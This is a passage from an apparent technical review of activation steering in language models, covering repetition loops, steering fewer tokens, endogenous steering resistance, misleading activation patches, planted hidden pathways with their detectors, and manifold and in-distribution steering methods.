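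Induction heads may activate these neurons. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports evidence for this from experiments that disabled both. But when Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers in which the heads and neurons occur, they found a clear match only in Gemma. Disabling the middle-layer neurons alone greatly reduced repetition with little harm to the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

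### Different mechanisms behind the same loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, showed that a model can produce the same loop through different internal processes. They gave Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and always picked the most likely next token. About 82% of the continuations ended in loops. For each loop, they built a second prompt that contained only two copies of the repeated phrase. Both prompts led to the same output, so they could compare what happened inside the model in the two cases.

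After ordinary text, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle. When the context contained only one copy of the phrase, the probability started much lower and rose steeply with further copies. Part of this difference arises because the researchers kept only those ordinary texts that led to loops.

The attention heads also behaved differently in loops that followed ordinary text and loops induced by examples. Two heads promoted the repeated tokens in both settings, but after ordinary text their effect peaked only in the second cycle, once there was something to copy. Another head contributed only after ordinary text, where almost all heads also weakly promoted repetition. In the loops induced by examples, some heads pushed increasingly against repetition.

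Random sampling affected the loops differently too. When the prompt already contained several copies, the model usually kept repeating the same phrase. After ordinary text, it often still looped, but on different phrases. An ordinary loop can therefore start before the copying heads take over, at least in small models. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes two mechanisms. One is a copying circuit that develops late in training. The other is a fallback that appears early, in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

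Loops can also begin when a model is uncertain. According to *Circular Reasoning* (2026), models that write out long chains of reasoning often start looping at an impasse. Just before the loop, words such as "But" and "Wait", where the next-token probabilities are spread widely, become more frequent and draw more attention. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that several open reasoning models looped on competition mathematics at low temperature, which favors the most likely tokens. Smaller models within a family looped more, and raising the temperature removed most of the loops.

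### Why loops are stable

Once a loop has formed, attention can hold it in place. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, a different group from the one that measured preference and utility, offer an argument based on how models such as Llama and Qwen encode position. These models rotate queries and keys so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where they are in the text. Suppose the text has been repeating every P tokens. The current query is then nearly the same as the query P tokens ago, and each key is nearly the same as the key P tokens before it. For the score s(t, i) that token t gives to token i:

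s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P)

The heads therefore attend to the same places in the phrase as in the previous repetition, retrieve nearly the same values and favor the same next token. This holds if the heads attend mainly to the recent, repeated text.

The researchers tested this by deleting the repeated text from the KV cache. Their method, LoopGuard, watches for low variety and high confidence in the output. When it detects a persistent loop, it deletes the repeated passages but keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the earlier text and some recent tokens. The tests used greedy decoding and long prompts designed to cause loops. One task was to extract data in a strict format, and the other was to draft and correct a text over and over. The table shows the share of outputs that looped:

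| Tokens kept in the cache | Qwen3 1.7B, extraction | Llama 3.2 1B, extraction | Qwen3 1.7B, redrafting | Llama 3.2 1B, redrafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| The first few and the most recent | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Those with the most attention | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| LoopGuard's selection | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Keeping the tokens that had received the most attention made loops slightly more common in the redrafting task, probably because the repeated tokens were receiving that attention. Timing also mattered, since 79.8% of outputs still looped when the researchers deleted tokens regularly instead of waiting for a loop.

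LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per output on average, so one deletion was rarely enough. It also detects loops with some of the same measures and thresholds that the study uses to count them, so milder repetition could go undetected and uncounted. But average output length fell from nearly the 2,500-token maximum to between 1,300 and 1,500 tokens, which suggests that many outputs ended normally.

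In an unsteered model, the repeated text itself sustains the loop. The KV cache is not an extra cause, because recomputing the keys and values from the same text would give the same numbers. With steering, recomputing them from the text alone would give different numbers, so the cache can be an extra cause.

### What steering adds

Steering acts on the model at every token, so a vector that favors the words in a loop can prolong it. If the vector adds 2 to the logit of the loop's next token at each step, a 0.2 chance of leaving the loop falls to about 0.03, and the loop's average length rises from 5 tokens to about 30. This would apply to toxic keywords under toxicity steering, but not to words that the vector doesn't favor.

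The effects of steering earlier tokens also remain in the key-value cache after the steering stops. If a prompt has 50 unsteered tokens and the program steers every output token, steered tokens make up 17% of the text after 10 output tokens and 90% after 450. If the attention heads in the layers above the edit weighted all tokens equally, they would therefore receive more of the steering vector as the output grew, even though the vector added to each token stays the same.

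*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that repeated steering compounds in this way across layers and tokens. Its method edits the cache once, after the model has read the prompt. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) also steers through the cache but changes only the values, because editing the keys lowered coherence to 27% at a steering strength of 1. That drop may come partly from disrupting positional information, since the cached keys contain the rotation described above and the values don't.

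None of the studies of repetition neurons, copying heads or LoopGuard involved activation steering, so applying their findings to steered models is an inference. The most direct evidence from steered models comes from Srivastav's language experiments, where repetition came with sharply concentrated token probabilities in some settings but not others. A narrowed distribution may therefore start some of these loops but not all. One could stop steering in the middle of a loop and recompute the cache from the text alone to separate the effect of the text from that of the cache.

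### Steering fewer tokens

If repeated pushes cause much of the damage, steering fewer tokens should help. The study of generation collapse in Llama found that steering only early tokens helped. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, went further and steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there. They tested Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting answers.

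Steering every token gave stronger control in some settings, but short steering often kept most of the control and preserved more accuracy on general questions and mathematics. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. The effect could also last through a long passage of reasoning and change the format of the final answer.

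A single push can partly replace many weaker ones. Suppose an attention head reads several tokens that all carry a push of strength λ. To have the same effect through the values, a push on one of these tokens needs the strength:

β = λ · (total attention to the steered tokens) / (attention to the chosen token)

With even attention to 128 tokens and λ = 0.1, β is 12.8, assuming that steering doesn't change the attention weights. This value fits the earlier finding that Gemma and Llama tolerated multipliers at least ten times higher on the last prompt token than on the whole prompt.

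Zhu and Zhu's experiments can't show whether the effect persists because of the altered activations or the words they produced. The experiments also measured task accuracy, not repetition.

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measured repetition. They steered a random subset of tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to reduce toxicity or to make the text express fear or sadness. In Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For emotions, steering 70% of tokens gave over 75% of the full effect. In Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens. Steering fewer tokens at the same strength per token also meant less steering overall, which may explain the lower perplexity and repetition.

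A follow-up, *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), compares methods that steer the same number of tokens but choose them differently. The simpler of its two new methods, CFP, steers the tokens whose activations have the lowest projections on the target direction. The other, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. Let e be how far the current projection falls short of a target, and ē a running average of this shortfall. The probability of steering the token is:

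p₀ + k₁e + k₂ē

The program limits the result to between 0 and 1. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it responds to the current and recent shortfalls, and p₀ sets the overall share of steered tokens. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B on ordinary instructions, with steering to reduce toxicity:

| Method | Tokens steered | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 23.0 | 1% |
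| Random choice | 50% | 30.2 | 4% |
| CLABS | 50% | 23.9 | 1% |
| Random choice | 80% | 39.9 | 9% |
| CFP | 80% | 27.8 | 3% |
| CLABS | 80% | 26.5 | 2% |
| Every token | 100% | 41.2 | 9% |

At 80%, random steering caused as much repetition as steering every token, while CLABS caused much less. The strength was the same, so the number of pushes can't explain the difference. CFP and CLABS also changed the target behavior more than the other selective methods did, so CLABS did not avoid repetition by having less effect. CLABS may also interrupt the feedback when a vector promotes a concept. A run of words about the concept would raise the projection, so CLABS would steer less as a loop of those words began. The experiments did not test this.

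Both studies also used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens already in the text. In the usual version, a logit of 20 becomes 18.2, which cuts the token's odds against an unused token about sixfold. The reported repetition occurred despite this penalty, so the same steering could cause more loops without it.

### Endogenous steering resistance

A steered model can also recover. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday tasks, such as organizing a closet, while steering every output token toward an unrelated SAE feature (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, ICML 2026). In one case, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation, although the steering was still on.

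The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature until a judge model rated the first attempts 30 out of 100 on average. The judge counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started over. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved on their first attempt in under 1% of responses. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses.

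The researchers then tried to raise the rate in the 70B model by adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic. In a separate test, they tried to lower it by removing 26 SAE features that they had found by comparing responses that matched their prompts with responses that didn't.

| Condition | Started over | Started over and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
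| Steering with the instruction | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering without the 26 features | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering without 26 random features | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The features seem to contribute to recovery, but most recovery still happens without them. On 20 new prompts, removing all 26 features lowered the rate of improved answers from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is only about three responses out of roughly 240.

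Much of the recovery probably comes from the model reading its own text. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic steered response, it corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections improved the answer. With steering on, the model corrected itself in only 2% to 3% of responses to the same prompts, and about half of the corrections helped. The comparison isn't exact, because the steered model started from the prompt alone, but it suggests that continued steering makes the model less likely to correct itself and its corrections less likely to help, at least when the problem is an unwanted topic.

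The researchers also examined why the model could stay on topic after a correction. Using a different scale, they scored continuations written under steering, which averaged 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 after on-topic text from the unsteered model. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. However, they included only corrected texts from cases where the correction had worked, so this selection may explain some of the remaining gap.

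Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the one that gave an average score of 30. At higher strengths, the output became repetitive and the model recovered less often, even though all the steered runs used a repetition penalty of 1.1. The penalty may also have helped the model change the subject by making the off-topic words already in the text less likely to be repeated.

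## Unused pathways that off-distribution activations can switch on

A model with off-distribution activations may still write fluently and give exactly the answer the researcher hoped for, but through a pathway it never uses on ordinary text.

A single neuron can provide an unused pathway. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, x − b), which is zero unless its input x exceeds the threshold b. Suppose x never exceeds 4 on natural text and b is 4.1. The neuron then outputs zero on all natural text, so its outgoing weights have no effect. Suppose also that the logit of "he" is 2 higher than the logit of "she", and that each unit of the neuron's output would add 5 to the logit of "she". A steering vector that raises x to 4.7 makes the neuron output 0.6, which adds 3 to the logit of "she" and puts it 1 above "he". A researcher who looks only at the model's answer might conclude that the vector contains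 the model's own representation of gender.

### The dispute over misleading patches

Researchers often draw such conclusions from activation patching, which runs a model on one prompt and replaces some of its activations with those from another prompt. If the model then gives the other prompt's answer, the inserted activations seem to carry the information that produced it. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation along certain directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn which directions to replace.

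Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

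Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in the activation from an input of 5 along the diagonal between the first two coordinates. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal seems to carry the input x, although the unpatched network uses only the third value.

The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. The researchers trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream to carry the order of the two names. They then patched each direction between sentences with the names swapped and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A 100% fall means that the model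 on average no longer prefers either name.

| What the researchers patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Many such directions exist because the MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding a direction that works is poor evidence that the MLP learned anything about the task. They expect the problem to be common and recommend patching the residual stream instead and running further checks on what the direction does.

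Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test of removing the disconnected part to the toy network's third coordinate, which the network does use. Only 20% of its effect remained, so the test would wrongly reject it. The same calculation leaves 40% for the misleading diagonal. But if we scale the remaining part back to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, both directions keep their full effect. The test therefore fails to single out the misleading direction in the toy network, with or without this rescaling.

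Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from real models weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they took to mean that the method had failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component that moves the preference halfway still matters, because several components may share a task. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction probably wouldn't work on other facts.

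Both groups accept that patching can activate a dormant direction, and both expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common. Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion" because they see such directions as simple facts about how networks represent information. They also find the experiments unconvincing. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the version of the original paper that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024.

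### Harmless and pernicious divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions move activations away from natural ones, a shift the paper calls divergence. In Llama-based models, mean-difference vectors, SAE reconstructions and DAS all produced activations that differed more from natural activations than two sets of natural activations differed from each other.

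Even copying one coordinate from one natural activation to another can produce an off-distribution activation. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless when the later computation ignores it, as with the inert directions discussed earlier. They call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behavior in situations that the researcher didn't test. In their example, a small network adds up the outputs of three ReLU neurons and answers "A" if the total is positive. It has two natural activations for each class:

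| Class | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The third neuron adds the first two coordinates and subtracts the other two. The result is never above zero for these four activations, so the neuron outputs zero. The difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it once to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third neuron now outputs 0.5 while the other two output zero, so the network answers "A" only because of a neuron that natural A activations never switch on. Adding the same vector to the second B activation also produces "A", but through a neuron that natural A activations do switch on. The same vector at an ordinary strength can therefore work through the normal pathway on one input and an unused pathway on another.

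The silent neuron can also change the model's answer in contexts that a researcher hasn't tested. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", which becomes more likely as a number from the context rises. By their formulas, natural activations produce "C" only when this number is above 1.25, but the patched activation produces it from 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts where the number is below 0.75 would see the expected "A" every time.

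Whether divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. The hidden pathway doesn't matter if the claim is only that a vector can make the network answer "A", but it undermines the claim that the network normally recognizes class A this way.

### Planting pathways to get ground truth

In a real model, nobody knows for certain which successful interventions used the wrong pathway, so a detector's results can't be scored against known answers. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their benchmark covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

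The models had to choose between "he" and "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that", or between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". Each configuration with pathways contains 24 planted units like the ReLU neuron described at the start. A unit reads the normalised activation x̃ along a direction u and outputs:

a = max(0, u·x̃ − b)

The threshold b is the highest value of u·x̃ on any benchmark prompt plus a small margin, so all the units are inactive on those prompts and the model's answers don't change. Natural activations vary a lot along half of the directions and hardly vary along the rest. A large push along a natural direction can therefore trigger the units that use the first half.

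The pathways come in four families, depending on where a unit's output goes:

- **Silent** pathways write directly to the residual stream.
- **Hijack** pathways drive one existing MLP neuron.
- **Distributed** pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range** pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the pathways on and off. They labelled an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on. In the opening example, switching off the neuron would change the answer back to "he", so the intervention would get this label.

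### Why distance is a poor guide

The obvious way to find edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation, the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations (local-PCA distance), and the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to shifts along directions in which natural activations vary little. Grant and colleagues take the part of the edited activation that lies off the fitted surface, add it to other natural activations, and check whether the answers change.

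Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the later layers instead:

1. Record the natural range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer.
2. Run the intervention again, clamping any neuron outside the range for the answer the model gave to the nearest end of that range.
3. Measure how much of the answer's lead disappears, and divide it by the typical lead in natural runs.

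In the opening example, clamping returns the silent neuron to zero. This shifts the answer from a 1-logit lead for "she" to a 2-logit lead for "he", a loss of 3 logits for "she". If the typical lead is 4 logits, HPC is 3/4, or 0.75. A harmless departure leaves the later neurons unchanged, so its HPC is zero.

The table shows how well each method separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Each cell gives the lowest and highest average AUROC across the four models and the relevant families. "Out of range" covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

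| Method | Gender, out of range | Verbs, out of range | Gender, in range | Verbs, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.44 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.43 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32–0.73 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.46–0.59 |
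| Distance in later layers | 0.57–0.90 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.35–0.48 | 0.56–0.91 |
| HPC, rarely active neurons only | 0.57–0.90 | 0.51–1.00 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.50–0.56 |
| HPC, all neurons | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC after projection | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.55–0.82 | 0.77–0.92 |
| HPC after local projection | 0.82–0.93 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, the nearest-neighbor and local-PCA distances were below 0.5 for every model and family, so wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the normal pathway often needs a larger one.

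Distance was better at identifying which interventions got most of their answer's lead from a pathway when Liu and Chen included failed interventions. On this question, the local-PCA distance scored 0.53 to 0.84. A long push is more likely to activate a pathway, but its length is a poor guide to whether a correct answer depended on one.

HPC did well on the first three families, but these are easy cases for it. For silent pathways, clamping nearly repeats the operation that defines the correct label. In-range pathways are a harder test. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 on natural text but are never high together. If an intervention sets both to 0.9, range clamping changes nothing, because each value is within its neuron's normal range.

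Two versions of HPC try to catch such combinations by first projecting the later activations onto a surface fitted to natural activations. With local projection, the AUROC for in-range pathways was 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models and 0.85 for verbs in Qwen. For gender, it was 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where 6 of 24 configurations had enough cases to score. No method in the benchmark detects in-range pathways reliably.

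Scores for single configurations are also unstable. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card changed several AUROCs by up to 0.21 and reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

### Training finds the shortcut

DAS often learned to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task with out-of-range pathways present, those pathways supplied most of the answer's lead in 81% to 100% of its successes. For verbs, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

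Directions that DAS had learned without any pathways present could also activate the pathways. When the researchers applied these directions at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength, 31% to 77% of the successes on the gender task relied mainly on out-of-range pathways. This is closer to ordinary steering, where the researcher first finds a vector and then increases its strength.

Liu and Chen added a training penalty for unnatural activations in GPT-2's later layers. On the gender task, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while DAS's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when they barred DAS from the directions the model normally uses. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still relied on out-of-range pathways.

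### How often unmodified models do this

Planted pathways can test a detector, but they don't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. Liu and Chen therefore applied HPC to the unmodified models and counted successes with a score above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. For standard patching, mean differences and DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia, and there were none in Qwen.

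They then barred DAS from using its original direction or the direction in which activations vary most. In Pythia 6.9B, the restricted DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The information probably extends over several directions, so DAS could still find a genuine one.

In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on verbs and 10 of 71 on gender scored above 1 under the same restriction. All of these occurred when the researchers edited the final token at layer 20, and they involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their natural range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no ground truth for an unmodified model. Clamping can also exaggerate a pathway's importance if later layers react to the clamping itself.

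The rates in GPT-2 and Pythia may be low partly because HPC misses some pathways. In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used out-of-range pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway that works through attention.

### Consequences for causal claims

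If steering or patching an activation changes a model's answer, the activation can control the answer, but it takes further evidence to show that the model normally uses it that way. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that steering with a refusal vector works mainly through attention values and MLPs, but unsteered models may refuse through other pathways.

Copying the whole activation from the other prompt is a useful comparison because the model computed all of it itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions together have the opposite effect. This fits the GPT-2 MLP result, where copying one direction shifted the preference by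 46.7% and copying the whole activation shifted it by −8%.

On a film-review task in Qwen2.5 0.5B, copying only the part of the last layer's output along a direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) had three times the effect of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found similar excesses in most of their tests, which covered fourteen models. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole activation, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess. A learned direction's large effect may therefore reflect how the direction was trained more than how the model works.

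Distance thresholds are a weaker safeguard. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, labels a patch pernicious if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2 and its effect is large enough. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, the AUROC of that distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. The threshold also looks too low. By the library's formula, normally distributed activations with 1,000 dimensions would have an average distance of about 32, so nearly all natural activations would exceed 2.

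Patching one location at a time can also miss how changes combine. According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), an explanation can fit every single-location measurement and still wrongly predict what happens when two attention heads change together. Steering often changes many tokens and several layers at once, so single-location patches may not explain its effects.

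## Whether keeping activations near natural ones prevents the damage

If distance from natural activations causes the damage, a method that stays closer to them but changes behavior just as much should leave the text intact. Showing that text gets worse under stronger steering is weaker evidence, because stronger steering increases both the distance and the change in behavior. Xu and colleagues assumed that distance drives the decay they fitted. Several newer methods try to limit the distance, but many also steer less strongly or replace a different part of the activation.

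### A straight line through a ring of weekdays

Suppose a model stores the weekdays as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The first four are:

| Day | Activation |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |

Adding the difference between Thursday and Monday to Monday's activation gives exactly Thursday's. Adding half the difference gives (0.05, 0.22), which is near the center of the circle. All seven days are between 0.8 and 1.2 from that point, so none is much closer than the others. The point halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday is (0.22, 0.97), which is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.25 from the next nearest days.

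Adding the difference twice gives (−2.80, 0.87), almost three times as far from the center as any weekday. An arc of twice the length ends at Sunday. Following the curve therefore avoids unnatural activations, but a stronger push then leads to a different day.

### Manifold steering

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B along curves like this one. The model answered questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and others about months, letters and ages. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 and averaged it over all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages, using the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and is open for letters and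 ages.

They compared paths along the curve with straight lines between the same averages. At 50 points on each path, they inserted the activation into a set of 16 prompts and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. A second curve, fitted to the unsteered model's answer probabilities, served as the standard for natural output. The distance between steered probabilities p and the nearest natural ones q is:

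−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is zero if p and q are identical. The table shows the sum over the 50 points:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Outputs on the curved paths were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones than outputs on the straight paths. Probability there moved steadily from one day to the next, whereas on straight paths it jumped between days that aren't neighbors. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single answer. Still, the average distance per point on the straight weekday paths was only about 0.02, so most of their outputs were close to natural ones.

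The researchers also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers. The activations they found bent toward the fitted curve, although the search rewarded only the outputs. On three of the four tasks, however, the researchers penalized unusual norms to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". Activations with unnatural norms may therefore produce natural answers too.

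The paper's appendix describes a confound in the main comparison. Linear steering replaced the whole activation with an average, which deleted any other information the activation held about the prompt. Manifold steering replaced only the part in the 64 fitted directions and kept the rest. Some of the damage from linear steering may come from this lost information.

### A manifold learned without labels

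In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks and the instruction-tuned version of the model, and restricted both kinds of path to the same 64 directions. They also tested their own method, which doesn't require the answer to each prompt or the order of the answers. It trains a small network to turn activations into codes, so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's answer probabilities. It then finds the path along which the code changes least in total.

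The table shows the distance from natural outputs. Its values aren't comparable with those in the previous table because the model and prompts differ.

| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 64 directions | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Curved, 64 directions | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned, whole activation | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

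The curve's advantage almost disappeared when both paths were in the same 64 directions. This suggests that much of the original gain came from preserving the rest of the activation. But neither path steered the model well, so the curve might still help when steering works. At the end of both weekday paths, the target day had a probability of only 4.9%, and a weekday was the most likely token at under 5% of the points along the way.

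The learned path gave the target a much higher final probability than the baselines did, at 20% for weekdays and 79% for ages. Its outputs were 12 times closer to natural ones than the baselines' on weekdays and 2.4 times closer on months, but further away on letters and ages. The baselines may have done better on those two tasks partly because they moved the model so little.

Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since their method replaces all 4,096 coordinates. None of the 22 learned versions restricted to the 64 directions beat the straight line, and they did not test a straight line through the whole space. Their network also learns which activations lead to similar answers, not which ones are natural. Its success on weekdays is therefore weak evidence about the effect of distance from natural activations.

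### In-Distribution Steering

In open text, one way to limit the distance is to choose a different strength for each token, as Finlayson and colleagues did to reach neighboring basins. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behavior. They measure distance from this group with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift in units of the natural spread along its direction. The strength α is then the largest value that satisfies:

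distance(h + αv) ≤ ε

The limit ε is the distance that 95% of the group lies within. If no strength satisfies the condition, the method uses the one that brings the activation closest to the group. It steers only in layers where the steering vector separates the two kinds of prompt well.

Suppose activations have one coordinate, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the target group, and the limit is two standard deviations. The method then pushes a token at 3 up by 11 and a token at 12 up by 2, so both end up at 14. With one coordinate, the method moves every token to the edge of the natural range. With more coordinates, tokens land at different points on the edge, but each is still more unusual than most of the group. The distance also covers only the directions that account for 40% of the variance, so an activation can be within the limit and still be unnatural in other ways.

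The researchers compared the method with constant steering and with MERA, an earlier method that pushes each token up to a threshold but doesn't limit its distance from natural activations. The effect is the share of noncompliant answers that steering corrected, and it is negative if steering made compliance worse. These are averages over three open-ended tasks and six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

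| Method | Effect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| Constant, multiplier 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Constant, multiplier 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering had by far the largest effect for a small increase in perplexity. The averages hide large differences between tasks, though. On the refusal task, constant steering with a multiplier of 1 had almost the same effect in three of the models, so the methods can be compared fairly there:

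| Model | Effect, In-Distribution | Effect, constant | Perplexity, In-Distribution | Perplexity, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 7.85 | 6.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 3.37 | 3.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.39 | 3.54 |

At equal effect, In-Distribution Steering, which limits how far activations move from natural ones, had higher perplexity than constant steering in all three cases. On the other two tasks, constant steering usually had little effect, so there are few fair comparisons. But In-Distribution Steering does seem to find a useful strength more reliably without tuning for each task.

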